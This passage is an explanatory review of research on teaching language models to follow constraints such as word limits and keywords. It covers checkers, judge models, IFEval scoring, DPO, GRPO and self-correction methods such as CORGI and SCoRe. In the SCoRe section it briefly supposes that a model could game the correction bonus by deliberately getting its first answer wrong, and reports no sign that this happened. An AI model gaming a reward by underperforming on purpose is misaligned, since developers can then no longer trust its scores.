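# Teaching language models to follow constraints through self-correction and self-generated instructions

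## What a constraint is, how it is checked, and how a model is trained

A constraint is an explicit requirement that a user places on an answer beyond its topic, such as a length, a format, a style, or a word that must appear. Language models often break constraints, even in answers that are otherwise good. Since about 2023, researchers have built benchmarks to measure how often this happens and have tried to train models to follow constraints more reliably. Some teach a model to correct an answer from feedback, while others train it on instructions, checks and rewards that the model has largely produced itself.

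Suppose a user asks a model to write a warm letter to a customer whose parcel is late, using at most 50 words and including the word "refund". The model answers: "Dear Ms Okafor, we are so sorry that your parcel is late, and we know how much you were looking forward to it. It should reach you by Friday. If it does not, we will gladly give you your money back." The letter has 41 words and is warm enough, but it breaks one of the three constraints because it offers a refund without using the word "refund".

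The word limit and the keyword are hard constraints, meaning that a short program, called a checker, can test whether an answer meets them. The checker for the word limit splits the text at the spaces and compares the number of pieces with 50. The warm tone is a soft constraint, which takes judgment to check. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use a judge model, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer meets a constraint. The standard for a soft constraint may also be vague. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "a funny tone", which two careful readers can disagree about in the same text.

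### How far to trust a checker or a judge

A checker tests the literal wording of a constraint and always returns the same verdict for the same response. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reprints the code for checking "exactly N bullet points", which counts the lines that begin with an asterisk or a hyphen and compares the total with N. The code finds no bullets in a numbered list, and it counts a row of hyphens meant as a divider as one bullet. Checkers for length or keywords also don't measure whether the response is well written.

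Judge models tend to be too lenient, at least when the constraints involve counting. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of checkers on answers to prompts with five hard constraints. GPT-4o judged that 81.5% of answers met all five constraints, while the checkers put the figure at 57.4%. With ten constraints, the figures were 65.7% for GPT-4o and 21.3% for the checkers.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of three human experts on 100 sampled cases that needed a judge. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority 88% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed among themselves (85%). The prompt showed GPT-4 how the request had grown, one constraint at a time, and without that history agreement fell to 79%, so the judge's prompt matters a good deal. The sample is small, however.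 The two results are compatible, since this one concerns open-ended answers and the earlier one concerns things a program can count. The sensible practice is to use a checker wherever one exists and a judge for the rest.

### Why several constraints are difficult together

If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets five constraints together with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten it is down to 35%. Harada and colleagues measured the real decline by taking 216 writing tasks and attaching between one and ten compatible hard constraints to each, so that the number of constraints changed while the tasks stayed the same. Some of their results, for models of 2024 and early 2025:

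| Model | Each constraint, five in the prompt | All five | Each constraint, ten in the prompt | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 98% | 90% | 98% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 72% | 93% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 57% | 85% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 32% | 72% | 2% |

Multiplying the success rates for individual constraints predicts the joint rate well if each rate is measured while the other constraints are present. These predictions missed the true joint rate by 4 percentage points on average at five constraints and by 2 at ten. Predictions from rates measured with each constraint on its own missed by 21 and 34 points. Failures are therefore close to independent, but a constraint is harder to follow when others are present. The worst case came from a coding test by the same authors, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within 79 characters 97%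 of the time when that was the only style rule and 2% of the time when there were five others. *SWE-IF* (2025), another coding benchmark, also found a steep drop, with most advanced models scoring below 50 out of 100 once a task had three or more instructions.

Accuracy also varies widely between kinds of constraint, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o had particular trouble with counting. Given one constraint at a time, it included required keywords in 98% of answers but wrote the required number of sentences in only 73%.

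### IFEval and the scores that papers report

Most of the results in this field are scores on IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues introduced. It has 541 prompts and 25 constraint templates, such as "answer with at most N words", "do not use any commas" and "wrap the entire output in JSON". Each template has its own checker. To create the prompts, Zhou and colleagues appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then reviewed the prompts by hand.

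IFEval produces four scores, because it combines two ways of checking with two ways of counting. Strict scoring runs the checker on the answer as written. Loose scoring is meant to accept near misses, such as an answer that ends with the required postscript but sets it in bold, which makes a plain text comparison fail. It runs the checker on eight versions of the answer: the original, and every combination of deleting the first line, deleting the last line and removing the markdown symbols for bold and italics. The answer passes if any version passes. This allows for a harmless opening line such as "Sure, here it is", but it also passes some real failures, since an answer that is too long may fall within the limit once its first line is deleted.

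Per-constraint accuracy, which the paper calls instruction-level accuracy, is the share of all constraints that the model met. Per-prompt accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model met every constraint. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.57% per constraint and 76.89% per prompt under strict scoring, and 85.37% and 79.30% under loose scoring.

An unlabelled "IFEval score" is therefore ambiguous, because papers report different measures. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, report loose per-prompt accuracy. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives strict accuracy per prompt and per instruction, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four numbers. The same GPT-4 answers from 2023 would score 76.9, 81.3 or 85.4 depending on the measure. That spread is wider than some of the gains claimed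 for training methods, so only scores of the same kind are worth comparing.

IFEval has also become easy. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with as few as two billion parameters score above 80% on it, so the paper introduces IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that IFEval lacks. Two other benchmarks recur in the experiments. FollowBench adds one to five constraints to a request, one at a time, and covers both hard constraints and soft ones such as style and situation. CFBench (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has 1,000 Chinese requests based on real use and uses GPT-4o to judge the answers. One of its scores gives an answer zero if it misses a top-priority requirement.

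### Fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Training changes the model's weights to make some answers more probable. Training methods differ mainly in the information they require about an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on a good answer to each request, raising the probability of that answer's tokens. The answers usually come from people or from a stronger model, and training on a stronger model's answers is a form of distillation. Fine-tuning on good answers alone gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

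Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a pair of answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected. For a request $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the chosen answer's probability, divided by its probability under the frozen copy, grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer.

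Checkers can build such pairs automatically. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled answers from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. They paired a preferred answer that met every constraint with a rejected answer that broke at least one. Fully correct answers were scarce. Qwen-72B produced them 26% of the time, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B did so 21% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning, with one GRPO step worked through

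In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward computed by a checker is called a verifiable reward. For soft constraints, the reward usually comes from a judge model or from a reward model, a network trained to predict the score.

A reward of 0.6 is good for a difficult request but bad for an easy one, so training uses an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the reward expected for that request. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the expected reward with a second network, which it trains alongside the model. It also clips each update to limit how much a single batch of answers can change the model.

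Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in training its DeepSeekMath model, keeps the clipping and drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same request and compares them with each other. If answer $i$ has reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four letters to Ms Okafor that meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of the three constraints. If the reward is the share of constraints met, as Ren and colleagues define it, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Their mean is 2/3 and their standard deviation is about 0.236. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (The standard deviation here divides by the group size, following the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing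 by the group size minus one would give ±1.22.) The update makes every token of the best letter more probable and every token of the worst letter less probable, including tokens unrelated to the constraints. The two middle letters contribute nothing to the update, even if one broke the word limit and the other left out the keyword.

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a letter that meets every constraint and 0 to any other. The advantages become +1.73 for the perfect letter and −0.58 for each of the rest, so the letter that met two constraints gets the same advantage as the letter that met one. If none of the four letters is perfect, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, which is known as the sparse-reward problem.

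This problem is worst on the requests where a model most needs training. In the table above, Llama 3.1 8B met ten constraints at once 2% of the time. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt in their training runs. At a 2% success rate, the chance that a group of 16 contains no perfect answer is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The real share of wasted groups would be higher because some prompts are harder than others.

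Partial credit reduces this problem. Ren and colleagues average the rewards over the constraints, and Pyatkin and colleagues add them up. With equal weights, both methods give the same advantages in the example, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. But if four letters each meet two of the three constraints, they still get identical rewards, and the model learns nothing from them.

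Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving extra weight to requests on which nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a single perfect answer among 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, whereas if eight of the 16 are perfect, each gets +1.

### Correcting an answer

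Self-correction means revising an answer after writing it. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues, divides the work into three roles: a model that writes the answer, a critic that gives feedback, and a refiner that repairs the answer. One model can fill all three roles.

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own output without any outside information. For example, it might be prompted to reread its letter to Ms Okafor and fix whatever departs from the request. This works only if the model notices that it wrote "money back" where the request requires the word "refund". With outside feedback, a checker reports that the keyword is missing, and the model only has to add it. Success with a checker therefore doesn't show that the model could have found the error alone. Many papers call both processes "self-correction", which makes them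 easy to confuse. Pan and colleagues, for instance, list a method named Self-Correction whose feedback comes from external metrics.

It also matters when the correction happens. If a model corrects a letter while answering, the user gets the repaired version, but the weights don't change and the next letter may well have the same fault. Developers can also use corrections as training data, to teach the model to get the letter right the first time. The repaired letter can be the target for fine-tuning, or the chosen answer in a DPO pair with the original as the rejected one. Some researchers instead train a corrector, a model trained to turn flawed answers into better ones, which they can run on live answers or use to produce training data.

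Researchers disagree about which part of this process produces the gains. Some think correction is a skill, and that a model learns to meet constraints by practising it on flawed answers. Others think revision and reinforcement learning help only to the extent that they are guided by reliable outside verdicts, from a checker or a stronger judge. A third view is that the main limit is the supply of training requests, which a model can increase by writing its own from a small seed set, as in Self-Instruct. The most ambitious view is that a model can also write the checkers and supply the rewards, so that training needs little from people or stronger models beyond a starting set of instructions.

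## The case that correction can be taught

A model that writes each answer in a single pass can't make use of a draft that is nearly right. The letter to Ms Okafor lacked only the word "refund", but asking for a new letter discards everything that was good about the old one. Three research groups have argued that repairing such drafts is a separate skill and that training improves it. They worked with models that are now old, from GPT-2 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, so their comparisons between ways of training the same model are more useful today than the scores themselves.

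### A corrector that learns from pairs of drafts

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, gave the job of revising to a second model. The first model, the generator, writes a draft $y_0$ for a request $x$, and its weights never change. The corrector reads the request and the draft and writes a new answer $y$. Together they define the distribution

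$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{y_0}p_0(y_0\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid y_0,x)$$

where $p_0$ is the generator and $p_\theta$ the corrector. In practice the system samples one draft and one correction instead of summing over all drafts, and it can feed the correction back in for another round.

No large collection of flawed drafts and their ideal repairs exists, so the training procedure, which Welleck and colleagues call self-corrective learning, builds one from the generator's own answers. It needs a value function $v(y)$ to score answers. For keyword constraints, the value is the share of required words that appear in the answer, which a checker can compute.

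1. Sample several answers to each request from the generator, score them, and put them in a pool.
2. Pair each answer with every higher-scoring answer to the same request. The worse answer becomes the draft and the better one the target.
3. Draw some of these pairs and fine-tune the corrector to write the target when it sees the request and the draft.
4. Run the corrector on answers from the pool, score the results, add them to the pool, and go back to step 2.

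A weak draft usually has many better answers to pair with, and some of them are completely different texts. A corrector that trained mostly on those could learn to ignore the draft and start over. Step 3 therefore favours targets that raise the score and also resemble the draft. For a draft $y$, it picks the target $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,[v(y')-v(y)]+\beta\,s(y,y')\big)}{Z(y)}$$

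where $s$ measures similarity, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities for that draft add up to one.

Suppose a draft contains two of four required words. One target includes all four but rewrites most of the sentence, for an improvement of 0.5 and a similarity of, say, 0.3. Another adds one missing word and changes little else, for an improvement of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.9. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the exponents are 0.8 and 1.15, so the corrector trains on the rewrite 41% of the time and on the small edit 59%. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 changes the exponents to 2.8 and 2.15 and the shares to 66% and 34%.

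The ordering of the pairs mattered more than this weighting. On CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing a given set of everyday words, the full method covered about 94.6% of the required words. Coverage fell to 93.5% when Welleck and colleagues drew the pairs uniformly. When they also included pairs that went from better to worse, it fell to 91.8%, barely above the 91.4% the generator reached alone. Step 4 also helped. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, a corrector trained only on the generator's answers solved 17.6%, and one also trained on its own corrections solved 24.0%.

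In the main keyword results, adding a corrector to a fine-tuned GPT-2 raised keyword coverage from 91.38% to 94.58% on CommonGen and from 91.50% to 98.77% on E2E, which asks for a description of a restaurant from a list of facts. Human raters found the corrected E2E text as fluent as the original. The edits were often sensible. Given the words "walk", "park", "bench", "dog" and "sit", the generator put a dog on a bench in a park, and the corrector kept that scene and added a man walking a dog. The corrector had up to three rounds and still relied on a checker to stop it once every word was present.

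A decoding algorithm can also produce these gains without a trained corrector. NeuroLogic, which forces required words into the text during generation, covered 97.70% of them on CommonGen by itself, and adding the corrector raised this only to 97.80%. On E2E the corrector did better than NeuroLogic (96.91%). Unlike decoding methods of this kind, which work for words, a corrector can learn from any score.

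Welleck and colleagues showed that a model can be taught to correct toxic text. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. Correction reduced that share from 52% to 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for a GPT-2 trained with PPO. The same commercial classifier supplied the training score and graded the results, so some of the drop may come from toxic text that the classifier misses.

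A corrector could also repair drafts from generators it had not trained with, including much larger ones. A 1.3-billion-parameter corrector trained with a generator of its own size raised GPT-3 Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.80% to 45.00%. Training on GPT-3 Instruct's own drafts raised it only slightly more, to 45.92%. In this test the corrector received only wrong answers, so it could not spoil right ones. With the small generator, accuracy on GSM8K was lower when the corrector revised every answer (21.26%) than when it revised only the wrong ones (24.22%).

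The last experiment gave the corrector a written comment along with the draft. For keywords, the comment named the missing words, and coverage on CommonGen rose from 94.58% to 95.88%. On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 74.31% to 81.76%, but the comments came from a larger model that could see the correct solution, and Welleck and colleagues offer that figure only as a test of feasibility. Even after three rounds of comments naming exactly which words were missing, about 4% of the keywords were still left out, which suggests that a model could get better at using comments.

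### CORGI: practice at using a critic's comments

Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2024), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, trained for that directly. Their method, CORGI, uses the same model to answer and to correct. After the model answers a request, an automated critic returns a score between 0 and 1 and a comment on what is wrong. The model then tries again with the whole exchange as input. The session ends at a perfect score or after a fixed number of attempts (four in training).

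In one task, the model has to finish a sentence in an exact number of words and end on a given word. The critic gives 0.8 for the right length and 0.2 for the right last word, and its comment includes the actual length or last word where these are wrong. Other critics are trained models, such as a sentiment classifier that predicts a product review's star rating, and the comment includes this prediction.

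The reward for a session is the best score in it:

$$r=\max_i s_i$$

The reward is the score of the best attempt, because anyone who has the critic can keep that attempt and discard the rest. Four attempts that score 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0.2 earn 0.8. A session that succeeds at the fourth attempt earns as much as one that succeeds at the first, so the reward doesn't favour a good first answer. PPO then updates the model on the tokens of its own attempts and skips those of the request and the critic.

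Reinforcement learning on the tasks could by itself explain a gain over the untrained model, so Bezalel and colleagues trained a baseline with the same critics' scores but only one attempt per request and no comments. At test time, every model received comments and was scored on its best attempt, out of 10 for Llama 2 7B and 20 for Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of requests on which that attempt met every constraint, for the five training tasks and four new ones.

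| Training | Llama 2, trained tasks | Llama 2, new tasks | Llama 3, trained tasks | Llama 3, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 55.4 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Scores only, one model per task | 71.4 | 53.9 | 87.6 | 83.1 |
| CORGI, one model per task | 73.7 | 54.5 | 92.8 | 84.0 |
| Scores only, one model for all five | 70.7 | 52.4 | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| CORGI, one model for all five | 74.6 | 58.5 | 90.8 | 85.2 |

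CORGI beat the baseline by 2 to 5 points in all four comparisons on the trained tasks. The new tasks better test whether the model learned a general skill, because each came with a critic the model had never encountered. One task was to sort students into groups that respected their preferences, and another was to find a word that used a given set of letters.

Training on all five tasks gave Llama 2 a gain of 3.1 points on the new ones. For Llama 3 the gain was a single point, from 84.2 to 85.2, and the CORGI models that trained on one task each did slightly worse than no training at all. Bezalel and colleagues do report a clear advantage for Llama 3 on three further tasks, two in programming and one that asks for a sentence with 20 to 30 given words. (Their overall average for the untrained Llama 3, 84.3, is lower than their own two columns imply, which is about 85.4, so the overall gain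 looks a point larger than it was.)

When a single model was trained on all five tasks, the baseline's first answers were at least as good as CORGI's. CORGI pulled ahead only after receiving comments, and its lead grew with each attempt. Another test, on the sentence-completion task, replaced each comment with a fixed message saying that the output was incorrect and to try again. Success dropped considerably, so much of it had depended on what the comments said, although the trained model still made better use of the fixed message than the untrained one did.

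This is good evidence that training can improve how a model uses comments. It is weaker evidence that users would notice a benefit, since the model needs a working critic and up to 20 attempts. Bezalel and colleagues expect critics to perform poorly on tasks such as creative writing.

### SCoRe: correction without a critic

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, removed the critic at test time. Their model answers a problem, is told in a standard instruction that there might be an error, and answers again. Huang and colleagues (2023) and Kamoi and colleagues (2024) had found this process, called intrinsic self-correction, largely ineffective in models not specifically trained for it.

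When Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked to look for an error in its answers to 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The request mostly led it to abandon right answers.

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of successful correction, and Kumar and colleagues tried two versions of this before building their own method, SCoRe. In the first, STaR, they collected two-attempt transcripts from the model and kept those in which a wrong answer became right. In the second, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, much as Welleck and colleagues did, but used one model to both answer and correct. They ran each version again with added examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last two columns show how many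 of all problems went from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
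| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning mainly taught the model to stop changing its answers. In the most extreme case, Pair-SFT with the added examples, the second attempt never changed the outcome. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

The other fault is that the errors in the training data do not match the errors the model makes later. The transcripts contain the mistakes the model made before training, and training changes those mistakes. Kumar and colleagues tested the model throughout fine-tuning on two sets of first attempts, a fixed set from the original model and a fresh set from the current one. The model got better at correcting the fixed set but worse at correcting its own current answers.

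Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, because the model always revises what it has just written, but it doesn't remove the collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn the same full reward by improving a poor first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it. With ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, the model learned to repeat its first attempt. SCoRe trains in two stages to prevent this.

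In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward. A strong penalty keeps the distribution of first attempts close to the original model's, so the model can't raise its reward by answering better at the start and has to do it by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second one:

$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is preferably above 1. With $\alpha=2$, a second attempt that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 1 + 2 = 3. Repeating a right answer earns 1, repeating a wrong one earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −2.

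With the bonus, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3 over both attempts, while two right answers earn only 2, so a model could learn to get the first answer wrong. There is no sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus, 62.6% without it, and 61.4% when the first stage was left out.

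Kumar and colleagues report a gain of 15.6 points on MATH, which is the change in the accuracy gap between the model's first and second attempts. Before training, the second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate than the first; after training, it was 4.4 points more accurate. Of the gain, 14.4 points come from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 from it correcting more wrong answers. After training, it still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers.

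Reinforcement learning on single attempts, a stricter comparison, reached 61.8% on the first attempt. Training in correction made the final answer 2.6 points more accurate than that, but the model had to write a second answer. This may be worth the extra computation. With 32 solutions allowed per problem, taking a vote among 32 independent ones raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 and revising each once raised it by 10.5.

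In the coding experiments, which used Gemini 1.0 Pro, SCoRe improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while the untrained model improved from 53.7% to 56.7%. These experiments also show the mismatch most clearly. The Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, almost matching SCoRe's 60.6%, but its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs.

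None of these tests includes a constraint on length, wording or format. The method would need little change to work with hard constraints, since it only requires a verdict on each attempt during training. Kumar and colleagues used reference answers and test cases for this, and a checker could do the same for constraints. Self-correction may also be easier with constraints, because noticing that a letter lacks the word "refund" only takes rereading it, whereas finding a slip in algebra can mean redoing the algebra.

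There are also reasons to think constraint violations would be harder to correct than maths errors. A repair can break a constraint that the draft met, as when adding a sentence about the refund pushes the letter past 50 words. A maths problem with one right answer has no such trade-offs. Soft constraints also have no reference answer. SCoRe shows that a model can learn to revise its answers without help and improve them overall, but other evidence is needed to show how far this holds for constraints.

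### Why practising on other errors fails

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found suggests a fix that takes less: including errors like the model's own in the training data. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, under conditions that should have suited it. They tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku, two tasks whose steps a program can verify.

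The researchers first fine-tuned models on correct solutions only and studied the mistakes the models made. For multiplication, they studied Qwen2.5, one of the three models in the main experiment, and a Gemma 2 model that was not in it. They then wrote a program that inserts similar mistakes, such as a forgotten carry. For the main experiment, they fine-tuned the three models on a mix in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors. They followed each error with a fixed phrase admitting the mistake and then the correct step. They trained the models on the admission and the correct step but not on the error, so that the models wouldn't learn to make it.

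The program imitated the models' errors closely. Wu and colleagues took 100 real multiplication errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 candidates for each error. The candidates included the exact error in 95% to 99% of cases.

The training still helped little. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after an error and let the trained model continue. Some of the errors had been inserted, and others came from the model trained only on correct solutions.

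On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of the inserted errors and 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 did best in multiplication, where it flagged 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

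That repetition suggests that inserted errors and natural errors occur at different kinds of steps. The program inserts an error at a random step, and at most steps the right continuation is still the model's most likely one. A natural error occurs at a step the model gets wrong, and when it tries again, the wrong continuation is still the most likely. An inserted error can therefore match a natural one digit for digit and still give the model no practice at the steps it gets wrong. If the same is true of constraints, deleting a keyword from a good letter would be poor practice for a model that omits keywords because it treats "money back" as an adequate substitute.

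This result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Welleck and colleagues, whose corrector repaired drafts from a generator it had never seen. Their generator stayed frozen, so training the corrector didn't change the errors it had to fix. In the maths tests with larger generators, the corrector was also given only drafts already known to be wrong, so it didn't have to recognise errors, the step that failed most often in Wu and colleagues' work.

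The study is limited by its narrow tasks and by models that are tiny by current standards. It also included no models trained with reinforcement learning, so it shows that one alternative fails but not that reinforcement learning would succeed.

### Learning from written feedback

In 2026, researchers returned to CORGI's question with stronger models. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes RL²F, a method that trains Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems in dialogue with a teacher model that comments on its attempts. The test tasks came from other fields, and the teacher was also present during testing.

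The score rose from 42 to 56 on the linguistic puzzles of Linguini, from 33.33 to 37.03 on programming problems from Codeforces, and from 20.47 to 23.56 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Reinforcement learning on the same subject without the dialogue left the scores almost unchanged (42.35, 32.77 and 20.47). These results are better evidence than CORGI's for a general skill of using feedback, because the gains are larger and the base model already reasons at length before answering.

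A user who asks for a letter usually wants the first version to be right and has no teacher model to correct it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns improves the second answer but barely changes the first, a pattern also seen in CORGI's first attempts. They propose two ways to improve the first answer too.

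One method is a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own better answers. The model writes an answer, reads a comment on it, and writes a revision. Training then makes the model more likely to give that revision in reply to the original request, without seeing the comment.

If GRPO calculates the advantage by comparing revisions only with each other, the model may learn nothing from comments that worked. Suppose a model writes four letters and only one meets every constraint, but after a comment on each, all four revisions do. Every revision gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. This happens often when the comments are good. If each revision succeeds 95% of the time, all four succeed in 81% of groups.

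Song and colleagues subtract the mean reward of the first answers instead. In the example that mean is 0.25, so each revision gets an advantage of +0.75. The updates shrink toward zero only as the first answers become correct.

The other method also trains the model to predict the comment. The loss then covers every token of the comment, which provides far more information about what went wrong than a single score. The trained model can also write its own comment at test time and revise its answer accordingly. Song and colleagues report that both methods beat single-turn GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. They didn't test the methods on constraint-following benchmarks, but a checker that identifies the broken constraint produces the kind of comment these methods use.

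### Correcting the step that went wrong

Another line of work focuses training on the step where an answer goes wrong. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) does this for mathematics with two rounds of DPO. The first teaches a model to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. The second gives the model a solution whose latest step is wrong and teaches it to prefer a continuation that flags the error and gives the right step over one that continues without acknowledging the error.

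Accuracy rose by an average of 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K across seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Going by the scores listed for each model, about 0.9 points of the MATH gain came from the first round, before any training in correction. The second round, which trained the models to correct errors, added about 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K. Those errors came from a fixed dataset, which Kumar and colleagues warn against. The small gains are consistent with their warning, although the study doesn't isolate the cause.

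*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on corrections to its own violations of constraints. The constraints apply to the reasoning the model writes before its answer, such as using only capitals, avoiding commas or staying under a word limit. The model starts to write, and an editor finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible, fewer than two tokens on average. The model then continues from the corrected text until the editor finds the next violation. Training raises the probability of the replacements alone. Scripts do the editing for the simplest constraints, and GPT-5 handles most of the rest.

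Qwen3-32B met 13% of these constraints before training. Fine-tuning on the complete repaired texts raised this to 40%, and training on only the replacements in those texts raised it to 87%. GRPO with a reward for compliance reached 64%. Compliance reached 97% when Yakovleva and colleagues kept producing new edits from the model's latest attempts.

The last ten points are further evidence for practice on current errors, but the model with fresh edits did worse on three kinds of reasoning instruction that were absent from training. It complied with them 34% of the time, compared with 68% for the model with the fixed set. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that fresh edits narrow the practice because they concentrate on the violations that remain in the trained kinds of instruction.

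They also tested self-correction on the constraints of IFEval, which SCoRe did not do. They taught Qwen3-32B to draft a response, review it against the constraint, and revise it if the review found a violation. The editor fixed lapses in this routine and reviews that had missed something. Training covered three kinds of constraint, with one constraint per prompt. On such prompts, accuracy rose from 85% for the untrained model to 89% after training, and to 96% when the prompt also asked for the routine. The 11-point gain has a margin of error of 8 points. On kinds of constraint not covered in training, accuracy fell from 93% to 91% with the routine, a difference that could be due to chance.

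The routine broke down mainly because the model's review missed most of the faulty drafts. Of 631 first drafts that violated a constraint, the model flagged and revised 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine.

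## The case that the outside check does the work

A second group of researchers attributes most failures of self-correction to the weakness in that last experiment, where the model overlooked most of its own errors. They argue that the valuable information is whether an answer is wrong, and that a model can't reliably judge this about its own work. If they are right, revision without an outside check adds little, and developers who have a check may do better to use it directly as a training reward.

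### Self-Refine

The claim that this group disputes comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which reported that a model can improve its own answers with no training and no outside help. The same model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and revises it based on that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. Each prompt contains a few worked examples, and the examples of feedback point to a specific phrase and propose a specific change. The model rereads all its earlier drafts and comments before each revision. The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough.

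Across seven tasks, Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 points on average. Three of the tasks show how uneven the gains were:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using 20 to 30 given words (coverage) | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Replying in a dialogue (preference) | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
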